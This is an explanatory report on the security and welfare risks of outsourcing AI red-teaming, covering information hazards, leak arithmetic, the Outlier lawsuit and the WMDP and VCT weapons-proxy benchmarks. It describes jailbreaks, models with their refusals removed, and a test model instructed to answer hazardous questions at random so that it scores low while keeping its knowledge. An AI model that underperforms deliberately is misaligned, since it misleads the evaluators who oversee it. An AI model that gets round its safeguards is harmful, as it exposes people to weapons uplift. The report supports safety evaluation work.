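# Handling dangerous material when outside contractors red-team AI models

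## What outside red-teamers produce and why it can be dangerous

Red-teaming an AI model means attacking it to find out where it gives harmful or forbidden answers. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) traces the term to US wargames in which part of a force played the enemy. Red stood for the Soviet Union, the enemy during the Cold War. Computer security specialists adopted the practice, and since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, developers of large language models have routinely red-teamed their models before release. They use their own staff and also pay outsiders, from freelancers who write offensive or criminal requests in bulk to scientists who can tell whether an answer about a weapon is right.

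Outside red-teamers produce attack data, which consists of prompts, jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to answer a request its developer trained it to refuse), the model's answers, and people's ratings of those answers. Developers need this data because they can't train a model against attacks they have never seen. Some of it could also help someone hurt others, and ordering it from contractors exposes it to people and companies that the developer does not employ.

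### From the developer to the freelancer

The developer usually starts by writing a specification that sets out which subjects it wants attacked, how many prompts it needs, in which languages, and what counts as a successful attack. It sends this to a vendor, a company that recruits and manages outside workers who write or rate data for AI developers. The vendor checks the workers to whatever standard the contract sets and pays them. The workers log in to a platform, which may belong to the vendor or the developer, where they type prompts and read the model's answers. Raters, who may be the same people, score the answers for harm, accuracy or quality. The batch then goes back to the developer, who uses it to measure how often the model fails or to train it to refuse.

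Anthropic describes the top of this chain in the system card, or safety document, that it published with its Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 models in September 2026. The company engages workers through "data work platforms" for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing, and its procurement contracts include wellness standards for these workers. The chain can include more companies when the subject is weapons. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) summarises an Anthropic trial in which participants drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Anthropic contracted the participants from two firms, SepalAI and Mercor, and a third, Deloitte, graded the plans.

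Vendors sometimes recruit users as red-teamers. *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) reports interviews with 17 people in China who do red-teaming or work close to it. Two were outsourced red-teamers whose projects depended on the client. One of the two said his company looks for "high-quality users", trains them as potential attackers and embeds them among its professional red-teamers.

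Gillespie and colleagues see the work moving from employees to third-party vendors, often overseas, and warn that piecemeal outsourcing makes the labour harder to trace. They are concerned about workers' rights, but this is also a security problem, because a developer that doesn't know who wrote a prompt can't tell who may still have a copy of it.

### What each item could give a malicious reader

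OpenAI's white paper on external red-teaming uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's concept of an information hazard. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines this as a risk that comes from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable some agent to cause it. False information, such as a wrong recipe, falls outside the definition. Because possible spread is enough, a file containing such true information counts even if nobody has stolen it yet.

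Bostrom distinguishes several kinds of information hazard. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea that a capable reader could work out alone. An attention hazard comes from pointing out an especially potent possibility, even one already in print, because someone who wants to do harm would otherwise have to search through countless options.

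How much a hazard matters depends on uplift, the extra ability a person gains from a model beyond what other available sources give. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes the common way to measure uplift in its brief on biological safety evaluations. Researchers give one group the model and another group only existing tools, such as internet search, and compare how well each does the task. The same comparison is useful for judging a leaked file. If the reader could learn as much from an afternoon with a search engine, the file gives no uplift, even if the text looks alarming.

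By that test most prompts are harmless. Anybody can type a request for bomb instructions, and the request teaches a reader nothing. But a specialist's prompt can create an idea hazard or an attention hazard even without an answer, because a good technical question points to the step where attempts tend to fail.

A working jailbreak can be dangerous even if it contains no weapons information, because it gives access to whatever information the model can provide until the developer fixes the flaw. A universal jailbreak, which works on many forbidden questions rather than just one, is much more useful to someone who steals it, because they can use it to ask their own questions.

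People worry first about the model's answer. Some answers can be misused without expertise. An outsourced red-teamer told Ren and colleagues that his team had generated fake information about weather disasters, with entertaining touches, and that leadership then thought it could promote the product on social media. Answers about weapons, though, are often unreliable. In Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5.1, reviewers found scaling errors of an order of magnitude, and yield and dose figures that were guesses. Users who knew how to challenge the model caught such errors more often, while those who didn't carried them forward. A novice who steals a raw answer therefore gets its mistakes too, and can't tell which parts are wrong.

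An expert's rating removes that protection, because anyone with both the plans and the scores could skip the failures and go straight to the plans an expert thought would work. On weapons subjects, the rating, often a single digit, may therefore be the most sensitive entry in the file. A written correction would be worse, since it would fix the error as well as identify it. Anthropic asked its specialists to score each scenario they developed with the model from 0 to 4 for uplift and from 0 to 3 for feasibility. A feasibility score of 3 means a credible route from start to finish that a motivated expert could follow without significant changes. The specialists judged the scenarios largely feasible. Ratings don't prove that a plan would work, however, and experts can disagree. Of the chemistry experts who tested Mythos 5.1, two compared its help to that of a knowledgeable specialist and another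 gave it a zero.

### Why a set can be dangerous when no single item is

A collection can be dangerous even when every fact in it is already public, because it saves the reader the work of choosing those facts from a huge literature, putting them in order and checking them. Bostrom has no separate name for this danger, but his concept of an attention hazard covers most of it.

The way red-teamers build their datasets makes this worse. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who create or reuse such datasets. Twenty of them treated the work as a search through a vast space of possible prompts, and judged attacks by how often they succeed, how much of the space they cover and how much they differ from one another. A buyer of stolen attack data would want the same qualities. In biology, the Frontier Model Forum divides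 the creation of a threat into steps, from the first idea through acquisition and production to release, so that evaluators can test a model on each. A thorough dataset has questions on every step, and with the answers and ratings added it begins to look like a plan. It also shows where the model's defences are weak. Bostrom observes that the better the defenders focus on their worst vulnerabilities, the more useful their conclusions become to an adversary.

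The size of a dataset is weak evidence of how dangerous it is. Researchers have openly published sets such as AdvBench, with 500 adversarial strings, and BeaverTails, with 30,207 question-and-answer pairs. The danger depends on the subject, whether the attacks still work, and whether somebody competent has checked the answers. Outsiders can rarely find this out about private sets. When Alvarado Garcia and colleagues invited 16 industry practitioners to talk, only three agreed.

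The usual defence is compartmentalization, dividing material so that each person sees only the part they need for their task. This limits what one worker can carry away, but it doesn't protect the place where the developer recombines the parts, as it must to use them. It can also narrow the testing. A red-teamer at a social-media company told Ren and colleagues that each of his team's four members monitored a separate list of keywords, and that their discussions never went beyond the lists to any broader goal.

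### Why some testers get a model without refusals

When a model declines to answer questions about a pathogen, an evaluator cannot tell from its low score whether it knows nothing or knows a great deal and is refusing. If the model has the knowledge, anyone who later finds a jailbreak can reach it, so developers try to measure that knowledge without refusals interfering. Anthropic keeps a "helpful-only" version of its models for this purpose. It reports that refusals lowered scores in red-teaming, uplift trials and some automated biology tests of Mythos 5.1, so it took several results from an earlier helpful-only snapshot, which still refused occasionally.

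Testing models without safeguards is common. According to the Frontier Model Forum, evaluators run many biological tests before the developer adds safeguards, except for tests of the safeguards themselves. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which runs such tests, says in discussing its bioweapons planning trials that trusted parties sometimes need the unprotected version to show the most the technology can do. Participants in those trials had up to two days to draft a plan. One group had only basic internet resources, and the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed.

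A tester given a model without the public product's safeguards needs no jailbreak, and the transcripts contain answers that the public product would have withheld. The login is more dangerous than any transcript, because anyone who has it can use the model to get answers to new questions.

### The people who do the work

Four separate risks attach to the workers, and a safeguard against one may do nothing for another.

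A worker may learn something dangerous on the job. A defensive exercise that Anthropic ran with Mythos 5.1 shows how much a person can pick up from a strong model in a short time. Five biologists with doctorates, each paired with a specialist in using language models, had 16 hours to devise protection for crops against a hypothetical engineered pathogen. Graders could not reliably tell the plant-disease specialists' work from the generalists', and seven of nine participants rated the task impossible without the model. The participants were highly trained and the task was benign, so the result is weak evidence about a freelancer with no scientific training. It does suggest that a trained generalist could leave a weapons project knowing more than before. Retention limits, the rules on what a vendor or worker may keep, where and for how long, apply to files and can't remove what a worker remembers.

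Specialists often have dangerous knowledge before the contract starts, and the vendor hires them for it. The vendor then holds a list of people who understand, say, nerve agents, along with their contact and payment details. Specialists can also learn more from the model they test. The biology experts who tested Mythos 5.1 gave it a median uplift score of 2, which on Anthropic's scale means that it saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields. A person who knows one part of a weapon could use the model to learn another. Governments use security clearances to decide who may see classified information, but a private vendor has to do its own vetting of people's identity, background and reliability before it gives them access.

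Someone may also target or bribe a worker for what they know, which Bostrom calls a knowing-too-much hazard. Red-teamers are not hard to find. Ren and colleagues recruited theirs through LinkedIn, X, WeChat and Discord, then asked the first recruits to bring in others. A hostile recruiter could do the same and offer more money. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues had a poor response from industry, which suggests that confidentiality holds against a polite request, but this is weak evidence that it would hold against a bribe. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, write that most AI experts fail to consider insider risks.

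The content can also harm the workers themselves. *The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming* (2024) cites earlier research in which repeated exposure to such content psychologically harmed crowd workers and content moderators. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) notes that red-teamers may suffer more than moderators, because they have to invent the abuse as well as read it, and that there is little research on red-teamers' mental health. Secrecy probably adds to the strain, since workers who aren't allowed to describe the material can't easily talk to friends about it.

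### How the chance of a leak grows with the number of people

A small calculation shows why headcount matters. It is illustrative, and its figures are invented. Let each person with access have a chance p of leaking the material during a project. One person keeps it safe with probability 1 − p. If n people act independently, all of them keep it safe with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one leak is

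1 − (1 − p)^n

If p, each person's chance of leaking the material, is 0.1%, the chance of a leak is about 2% with 20 people and about 63% with 1,000. If better vetting cut p to 0.01%, the chance with 1,000 people would still be about 9.5%, nearly five times that of the 20 people without extra vetting. Getting the larger group down to 2% would require a p of about one in 50,000.

Leaks are not fully independent, because workers share a platform, and one break-in there can expose everyone's material at once. If the platform has a 5% chance of such a breach, the total risk for the group of 20 is about 7%, most of it from the platform rather than the workers. Workers also influence each other, for instance by swapping prompts in a chat group. In the extreme case, where all 1,000 leak together or not at all, the chance of any leak drops to 0.1%, but that leak exposes everyone's material. The probability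 p also varies between workers. An adversary offering a bribe will look for a worker with debts and wide access, whose p may be far above the average.

The formula also leaves out how much harm each leak could do. A thousand freelancers who each hold a few crude insults may be a smaller danger than 20 specialists who each hold a complete set of rated answers about a pathogen. A smaller group also means more work for each person. To fill an order for 10,000 prompts, 1,000 people write ten each, while 20 people have to think up 500 each.

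## Freelancers paid to write harmful prompts: Anthropic in 2022 and Outlier in 2025

Between November 2021 and June 2022, 324 crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, wrote 38,961 attacks on Anthropic's language models. Anthropic did not know what expertise any of them had. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes the project in unusual detail, including the wording of the warnings. The largest model had 52 billion parameters, the learned numbers that make up a model, and was far weaker than anything a developer would send to red-teamers today. Freelancers still do this kind of work, and comparing this project with a later one shows what changed when a vendor started telling them what to write.

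### A crowd that chose its own topics

Anthropic recruited 307 of the workers through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and 17 through the freelancing site Upwork. All were based in the United States. Mechanical Turk workers earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for a set of five conversations and could finish at least two sets an hour, so they could earn at least $15 an hour, California's minimum wage. The Upwork freelancers earned $20 an hour.

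Before each attack, the worker wrote a short description of what they planned to try. They then chatted with the assistant, usually for one to four turns. At every turn they saw two possible answers and picked the more harmful one. Anthropic never defined "harmful", so the workers used their own judgment. At the end they rated the attack's success from 0 to 4. Anthropic used the picks to train a second model that scores answers for harm, then used the scores to make the assistant safer.

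Anthropic's instructions were loose. Workers had to make the assistant "behave badly", be creative, avoid obvious profanity and stick to one topic per attack. Anthropic gave them a short list of example topics but required none of them, and it encouraged workers to stay within their own tolerance for risk. It told them what sort of content they might see, why it was collecting it, and that it might publish the transcripts without their names. It also suggested taking breaks, going for a walk, or switching to milder tasks for a while.

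Anthropic was more careful with a follow-up task, in which people read and rated conversations that others had written, because reviewers can't choose the subject as attack writers can. It gave this work only to Upwork freelancers, whom its researchers knew better, and paid them by the hour with no quota. The freelancers could preview a conversation and skip it, and they shared a Slack channel with the research staff.

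Reviewers labelled a random sample of 1,000 conversations by subject. The most common labels were discrimination, hate speech, incitement to violence, non-violent wrongdoing such as lying and cheating, and bullying. Child abuse, self-harm and terrorism came up less often. Among the five common subjects, attacks involving non-violent wrongdoing succeeded relatively often, perhaps because such requests are subtler. Ganguli and colleagues also found a group of 916 attacks that tried to extract personal information. Some of the addresses the model gave were invented.

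The crowd's data had gaps. The models had trained partly on computer code, yet the researchers saw no attack that asked for malicious software. Anthropic's own staff, attacking the models informally, found a class of successful attack that was missing from the crowd's data. Some workers also padded their output by reusing one template for requesting insults and changing only the target. They were paid by the set, which gave them a reason to do this.

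### Why Anthropic published the attacks

In August 2022 Anthropic put the dataset online for anyone to download, with transcripts, the workers' success ratings and the model's harm scores. Ganguli and colleagues gave reasons for and against releasing it. In favour, they argued that other researchers could use the data to build filters, study what successful attacks look like and automate red-teaming. Few of those researchers could afford to collect it themselves, since the crowdworkers had cost at least $60,000, or about $1.50 an attack, before any engineering or computing. Researchers had also found an earlier release of about 5,000 hostile conversations with chatbots useful.

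The Anthropic team described several risks of releasing the data. Someone could use it to train a deliberately harmful model, and that June an independent researcher had already trained "GPT-4chan" on posts from a notoriously racist message board and deployed it. Release could also expose flaws in systems already in use, upset readers, leak personal details that the team's filter had missed and bring Anthropic bad press. The team consulted academics and people from three companies that were deploying language models, most of whom favoured release. It decided that the benefits outweighed the harm, but regretted having made the decision "in a vacuum" and wanted a neutral forum for such questions.

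Anthropic's decision to release the data holds up well. GPT-4chan was a warning about misuse, but it also showed that anyone who wanted a hateful model could already build one from public posts, so Anthropic's data gave them little extra help. The ratings were harmless because a crowdworker's rating, unlike an expert's, shows only that an answer looked bad to someone who may have known no chemistry. The weak point is that a release can't be undone. If a later reader had found something dangerous in the data, Anthropic could have deleted only its own copy.

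Practice since then seems to have split by subject. Academic researchers still build and share attack datasets, including the openly published sets mentioned earlier. For weapons, companies now tend to publish results without the underlying conversations. Anthropic's September 2026 system card gives expert scores and summarises reviewers' opinions, so outsiders can't check the judgments as they could the 2022 ratings. Ganguli and colleagues partly predicted this, writing that most organisations had strong incentives not to share their findings and that the problem would get worse as more capable models produced more harmful material.

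### Outlier's project guide

Scale AI, a large data-labelling company, runs a platform called Outlier on which freelancers write and rate training data for AI developers. In 2025 Business Insider obtained training documents for Outlier's red-teaming work, including a 46-page project guide. The guide listed categories of harmful prompts, including bomb-making, and included an instruction not to use personal judgment. Its only absolute ban was on sexual content involving minors, which the law already bars most people from producing. One worker earned $55 an hour, nearly three times what Anthropic had paid its Upwork freelancers.

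A list of categories fixes the most obvious fault of the 2022 data. People who choose their own subjects write many insults and few prompts on rarer, nastier subjects, so a developer who needs prompts about explosives has to ask for them. Ruling out personal judgment may also have had a practical purpose, since a client paying for thousands of ratings wants them to mean the same thing whoever gave them. When Anthropic compared several people's ratings of the same attacks in 2022, the raters agreed poorly. Their score on Fleiss's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, was 0.32. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the scale to success or failure.

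But a worker's judgment is also a safeguard, and probably the cheapest one available. The worker is the first to see that an answer has become alarmingly specific. If only one subject is strictly off limits, and workers have orders not to rely on their own judgment about the rest, it is unclear why any of them would stop at that point. A vendor could tell workers to end the conversation and call a supervisor when an answer about a weapon looks real, without their having to know whether it is correct.

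The guide itself is sensitive because it shows what a client wants attacked and how the vendor sorts the results. Business Insider obtained a copy, so such documents can leak, and Scale AI had left some other documents publicly readable.

Scale AI says it gives workers advance notice of sensitive material and lets them opt out. Workers told Business Insider that they could refuse only by leaving the project. Both accounts may be accurate, since leaving is a way of opting out, but a freelancer who leaves gives up work that pays $55 an hour. A reviewer on Anthropic's 2022 task could skip a conversation and keep earning. This difference matters for security as well as the workers' welfare, because people who feel trapped in a job, or who have just lost one for refusing a task, have a grudge and may still have the material.

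### What the work does to people

Anthropic's reviewers mostly seemed to enjoy the work. When asked how the task made them feel, on a scale from 0 to 4, they gave "upset" an average of 0.31 and "attentive" 1.73, and one wrote that the tasks were "so fun". These ratings are reassuring about that project but weak evidence about others, because they come from 49 responses by 15 people who chose to answer, read only text, and could skip whatever they disliked.

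In *When Testing AI Tests Us*, Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025) attribute the extra strain that red-teamers face, compared with content moderators, to role-play. A red-teamer has to imagine wanting something terrible, play that person convincingly, and record the result before starting again. They call this "interactional labor" and argue that taking part in something harmful injures people differently from watching it. Their evidence is partly about real violence. US veterans who had killed in war had more symptoms of post-traumatic stress than other veterans, even after researchers accounted for each veteran's exposure to violence, and slaughterhouse workers show similar symptoms.

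Pendse and colleagues cite a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment to answer the objection that a red-teamer kills nothing and knows that the other party is a program. Participants had to give electric shocks to a learner for wrong answers. They knew the learner was a computer character but still showed physical signs of stress, and some of that stress remained when they could only exchange text with her. The experiment is good evidence that people can be distressed by something they know is unreal. It is much weaker evidence of lasting injury, since an hour of stress in a laboratory is very different from a disorder.

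Red-teamers themselves provide more direct evidence. In research and press accounts cited by Pendse and colleagues, they describe guilt, nightmares, intrusive thoughts and constant vigilance. Evan Selinger and Brenda Leong, who have done red-teaming, wrote in the Boston Globe that it takes "a deep emotional toll". These accounts establish that the harm happens but can't show how often. Gillespie and colleagues point out in an earlier version of their paper, *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024), that volunteers and crowdworkers get whatever support the organiser is willing to provide. Many have no health plan through an employer.

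Some of the support conflicts with secrecy. Anthropic set up its Slack channel so that reviewers could share examples and talk about the work, because trust-and-safety professionals, who manage harmful content at technology companies, had advised that workers cope better when they can support one another. That was fine for a dataset full of insults, but on a weapons project the same channel would undo compartmentalization, because everybody would soon have seen the worst examples. A developer could instead pay for a counsellor who has signed the same confidentiality agreement as the workers. This would cost more than a chat channel, but it is hard for a company to defend leaving workers to cope alone when it has forbidden them to talk.

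### The lawsuit over graphic content

Six contractors sued Scale AI, Outlier and a related company, Smart Ecosystem, in a federal court in California on 17 January 2025. They want to represent everyone who did similar work, and they accuse the companies of negligently failing to provide a safe workplace, according to a summary of the complaint, *Outlier AI Taskers File Class Action Lawsuit* (2025). One plaintiff says she had to search for an image that fitted a category of sexual crime and write a matching question for the model. Another says she had to answer messages from real people who wanted to end their lives, which is closer to staffing a crisis line than to red-teaming. The plaintiffs report nightmares, insomnia, depression, anxiety and post-traumatic stress disorder.

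They also dispute that Scale AI offered the protections it describes. Inc.'s *Scale AI Sued For Subjecting Contract Workers to 'Depraved' Content* (2025) reports that each of the six says nobody warned them about the material before they started. They allege that when workers complained, the companies removed them from projects or from the platform. A lawyer for the plaintiffs said workers who asked for the promised therapists met "laughter or silence".

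Scale AI contests the suit. Its spokesman, Joe Osborne, told Inc. that training models to prevent abusive content is critical to safety. He said some projects involve sensitive material, but the company does not accept projects that may include child sexual abuse material. He also said courts had dismissed the same law firm's earlier claims against technology companies. The one such case that Inc. describes was about the use of consumer data for training, so it has little bearing on whether these workers were hurt.

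The case is probably still pending. The law firm Epstein Becker Green wrote in an undated commentary that the court was still considering the claims, which rest on negligence and California's unfair-competition law. Another law firm, King & Siegel, mentions the case only as a separate suit in a later account, *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline*. Neither firm reports a ruling or settlement in this case.

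The $12.5 million settlement is from a different case, about whether Scale AI wrongly treated its workers as independent contractors. A state court has given the settlement preliminary approval. It covers people who worked for Scale AI while living in California between December 2020 and February 2026, and Scale AI denies liability. The federal Labor Department also investigated the company but dropped the investigation on 9 May 2025, according to Gazetteer SF, with no reported action against Scale AI. Neither the settlement nor the investigation established whether disturbing prompts injured anyone.

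The plaintiff in the contractor case made one allegation relevant to security, that Scale AI monitored workers with software that took periodic screenshots of their computers. A vendor could use such software to catch someone copying attack data, but each screenshot of the data would create another copy of it.

### What an open crowd can safely write

On most subjects, freelancers can be given nearly all of the red-teaming. The developer learns from insults, bullying, requests for help with cheating and crude demands for something illegal, and a thief who stole them would gain nothing. Testing whether a model refuses a question about explosives requires only someone who can type the question and see whether the model refuses, with no knowledge of chemistry. People with varied backgrounds will also phrase the request in ways that a small team of engineers would not think of.

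Ganguli and colleagues noticed that some workers had asked the model for instructions for making bombs or illegal drugs, and the researchers had no idea whether those workers could tell a good answer from a bad one. A high success rating might mean that the model had given away something dangerous, or that it had produced confident nonsense. Because the rating doesn't show whether the instructions would work, it is nearly useless to a criminal and to the developer. The developer can count how often its safeguards failed but can't tell how serious the failures were.

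It would be a mistake to rely on workers' lack of expertise for protection, because the model can supply what they don't know. In 2022 the model often could not provide much dangerous information. But with a strong model and a working jailbreak, a freelancer who knows nothing about explosives could get a correct answer and save it without realising what it was. The version of the model therefore matters more than the wording of the prompts. A developer can reasonably let a crowd attack the public product with its safeguards on and a filter that hides weapons answers from workers, but giving the same crowd a version that never refuses would be reckless.

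The workers' ignorance is also an assumption. Anthropic collected its data anonymously and did not know who had relevant training. Two-thirds of the 115 workers who filled in its demographic survey had a college degree or more, and a group of several hundred people may well include a chemist. The 2022 recruitment would not have kept out someone who joined to learn how to break the model.

An open crowd is usually larger than it needs to be. Roughly 50 of Anthropic's 324 workers produced about 80% of the attacks, more than 600 each. If each person has a 0.1% chance of leaking, the invented figure used earlier, the chance of at least one leak is about 28% with 324 people and about 5% with 50. A leak would hardly have mattered here, because Anthropic was going to publish the results. A developer that needed secrecy could run a short trial on harmless subjects, keep the productive workers, and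 vet only those before giving them anything sensitive. It would lose some variety, and it still couldn't rely on them to judge whether an answer about a nerve agent was right. For questions like that, Ganguli and colleagues suggested bringing in outside organisations that specialise in the subject, and giving crowdworkers a way to flag conversations that need an expert.

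## Testing weapons knowledge with stand-in questions: the WMDP benchmark

Specialists can judge a model's answers, but their questions can themselves be sensitive. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, or WMDP, is meant to avoid this by using proxy questions, which test knowledge close to a dangerous subject without containing the dangerous information. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, built it in 2024 with Scale AI, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and several universities, and they put the questions online for anyone to use.

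*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reports a set of 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biological, chemical and cyber weapons, which cost more than $200,000 to produce. Researchers now use a smaller version with 3,668 questions. *ICCU* (2026), a paper on making models forget dangerous knowledge, lists 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. On the original count, each question cost about $48, compared with about $1.50 for each attack that Anthropic's crowdworkers wrote in 2022. Much of the difference presumably paid for specialists' time, since several of them had to look at every question. The set has no nuclear questions. For that subject, Anthropic has instead used a list of indicators from government specialists.

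### How specialists wrote questions they could publish

The specialists started from a threat model, a description of what an attacker would have to do and where a language model might help. In biology, it covers choosing, designing, building, testing and releasing an agent. In chemistry, it runs from obtaining materials to using the weapon, and in cybersecurity, from studying a target to keeping control of it after the break-in. The specialists wrote questions that an attacker might face at these stages, but limited what they asked about some of them. For example, they wrote nothing about releasing a pandemic pathogen beyond what their questions on historical attacks already covered.

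They also ranked knowledge by how dangerous it is. General science, such as what mitochondria do, is at the bottom, and a useful model has to know it. Instructions for a weapon are at the top. WMDP's questions come from between the two, where the specialists looked for three kinds of knowledge: precursors, which an attacker would have to learn first; neighbours, which are subjects close to the dangerous one; and components, which are single parts of the dangerous whole.

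Suppose an examiner wants to know whether a locksmith could open a particular bank's safe, but can't print the method in an exam paper. The examiner could instead ask how combination locks work (a precursor), how to open an ordinary office safe (a neighbour), or how to use one of the tools the job requires (a component). A candidate who fails all of these questions almost certainly couldn't open the bank's safe, but one who passes might still be unable to do it.

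At least two experts from different organisations checked the quality of every question. The team immediately dropped any question that even one expert considered sensitive. Most of the concerns were about biology and chemistry, where two more experts judged each question. Outside lawyers also helped to check the set against US export-control law, which restricts the sharing of some weapons-related information.

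The team removed 122 biology questions as too sensitive, about one for every 12 it published. It kept them as a private test of whether the public questions were a good stand-in for the dangerous ones. So although the project was meant to produce only publishable material, its organisers still had a small set of sensitive questions to protect.

### What the published set gives away

The experts judged the questions one at a time, which leaves open how dangerous the whole collection is. Li and colleagues concede that WMDP "may inadvertently serve as a roadmap for malicious use". They also published a collection of scientific papers related to the biology questions, for use in research on removing knowledge from models. According to *Deep Ignorance* (2025), which used the collection to build a filter for training data, it contains 24,453 papers, and Li and colleagues did not disclose which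 paper each question is based on. Withholding those links helps because they would lead a reader straight to the papers that specialists considered relevant, whereas the full collection saves little time.

The decision to publish looks reasonable. When the benchmark came out, GPT-4 already answered 81.6% of the biology questions correctly, so anyone with access to it could get most of the answers without the benchmark. A reader can still learn from the questions what is worth asking, an attention hazard, but the specialists had removed the questions they thought would help most.

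### Why a high score is hard to interpret

GPT-4's result also shows that the biology questions left little room for measuring better models. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* puts the human expert baseline at 60%, which GPT-4 had passed from the start. Justen (2025), in *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, tested 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025, and several matched or beat the experts on WMDP's biology questions. A SecureBio researcher said in a talk, *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, that many biology tests are "pretty much saturated", meaning scores have little room to rise.

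This doesn't show that those models could help someone build a weapon. Li and colleagues say that a high-scoring model may be unable to combine its information into the right sequence of steps. Many of the questions also come from open-access papers that were probably in the models' training data, so a model could have memorised the answers. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, compare the questions to a science quiz. They think a low score on such tests is a good sign that a model adds little risk, while a high score is "highly ambiguous".

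The multiple-choice format also inflates the scores. For *Deep Ignorance*, researchers gave three models the four possible answers to each biology question but not the question. The models scored between 50% and 55%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing, so the wording of the answers gave away the right one in many cases. The researchers marked 405 of the 1,273 questions as open to such shortcuts and kept the other 868 as a harder version.

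A little arithmetic shows how much this matters. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses at random on the rest, its expected score is

k + (1 − k)/4

In *Deep Ignorance*, a model trained on unfiltered data scored 52.8% on the full set and 43.2% on the harder version. If it guessed at random among the four options whenever it didn't know the answer, it knew about 37% of the answers on the full set and 24% on the harder version. By that estimate, shortcuts made the model appear to know about 50% more than it did.

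Low scores can also be misleading. A later version of *Controlling risks of AI in chemical science with agents* (2023) used WMDP's chemistry questions to test a safeguard. For comparison, it tested a model instructed to pick a random answer whenever a question looked hazardous. A model that follows this instruction will score poorly but still has the knowledge, and a user who got around the instruction would have access to it.

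Knowledge of a stand-in subject also may not predict knowledge of the dangerous one. The best evidence that it does comes from the 122 private questions. Li and colleagues tested two models on them, before and after removing dangerous knowledge from each, and the scores were close to those on the public questions each time. But the private questions came from the same project and had the same format. The result suggests that a model that knows the published facts also knows the withheld ones, but provides little evidence about whether it can use either.

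Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models*, object to replacing pathogens associated with weapons programmes with safer ones in test questions. Less has been published about laboratory work with tightly controlled pathogens, but much has been published about how states used them as weapons. A model trained on that literature could therefore do better or worse on questions about the real agent than on questions about the stand-in, and the only way to find out is to ask about both. The paper's own benchmark has 1,010 open-ended prompts, some of which name real agents. It has no answer key, which makes the prompts safer to hold.

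Running the test can create dangerous material even if the prompts are safe. In a pilot, 15 specialists rated 942 answers from a single model on accuracy, completeness, safety and other criteria, leaving a file of expert-rated answers about dangerous bacteria. Ackerman and colleagues withheld the model's name. The model was freely available and refused few requests, so naming it would have told attackers which one to use.

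### What researchers use WMDP for now

Ho and Berg reviewed the biological testing of eight AI companies in June 2025 and found WMDP among the three public benchmarks that appeared most often in their safety documents. WMDP is probably more useful now for research on removing knowledge from models, which was half of its original purpose. Li and colleagues retrained the model Yi-34B to forget dangerous biology. Its score on WMDP's biology questions fell from 76.3% to 30.9%, not far above guessing, while its score on a broad test of general knowledge slipped from 72.9% to 69.0%. The model also lost harmless knowledge, with its score on ordinary virology questions falling from 56.6% to 27.7%. In a separate test on cybersecurity, further training restored the forgotten knowledge, so the method offers little protection when anyone can download and retrain the model.

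*Deep Ignorance* tried removing the knowledge at an earlier stage, by filtering documents out of the training data. The strictest filter lowered the biology score from 52.8% to 39.9%. *ICCU* used WMDP for the same general purpose in 2026. High initial scores aren't an obstacle in this work, because researchers are trying to lower them and a high score leaves more room to fall. The work also depends on the questions being public. A graduate student can download WMDP and test an idea the same day, without vetting or a confidentiality agreement.

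### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety instead withheld the questions for their Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). *An Expert Virology Benchmark*, published in the Center's own AI Safety Newsletter, describes the VCT as a test of whether a model can troubleshoot complex laboratory procedures. Its 322 questions, many with images, draw on practical know-how that people seldom write down. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities.

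Models outscore the experts here as well. Justen found that OpenAI's o3 scored about twice as high as expert virologists on the questions without images. In April 2026 SecureBio tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0%, higher than every expert who had taken the test. Ho and Berg consider VCT much more informative than WMDP, because the skills it tests are closer to those needed to make a pathogen. They still doubt that any written test can show how much a model would help an amateur in a laboratory.

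VCT also leaves out openly hazardous material, so it is a proxy test too, though its questions are closer to dangerous knowledge than WMDP's. Keeping the questions private makes them less useful to an attacker and keeps them out of training data, where a model could memorise them, but it also makes mistakes harder to find. Outsiders discovered the shortcuts in WMDP because they could download it and test models on the answer choices without the questions. Only people with access from SecureBio could run the same check on VCT.

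SecureBio has since written tests that go further, including the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which asks about work on pathogens that a panel of experts considered especially open to misuse. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the questions, leaving too few answers to measure much of its knowledge. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives results on this test and on VCT's text-only questions for a model whose weights anyone can download. Testing knowledge matters more for such a model because users can retrain it not to refuse.

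### Cheap tests for every model, experts for some

*Benchmark Early and Red Team Often* (2024) proposes pairing open proxy tests with restricted red-teaming. Li and colleagues similarly suggest that a model scoring above some threshold on WMDP could go to biosecurity experts for closer testing. A developer can run the open test on every version of a model for very little money and use the sensitive questions only when the result warrants it, so fewer people handle them, and less often.

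The threshold stops being useful if every leading model beats the experts on the open test, because all of them then go on to the restricted stage. Developers can still use WMDP to exempt small models and early versions of large ones from that stage. For the strongest models, they would need a harder first test or would have to assume that specialists are always necessary.

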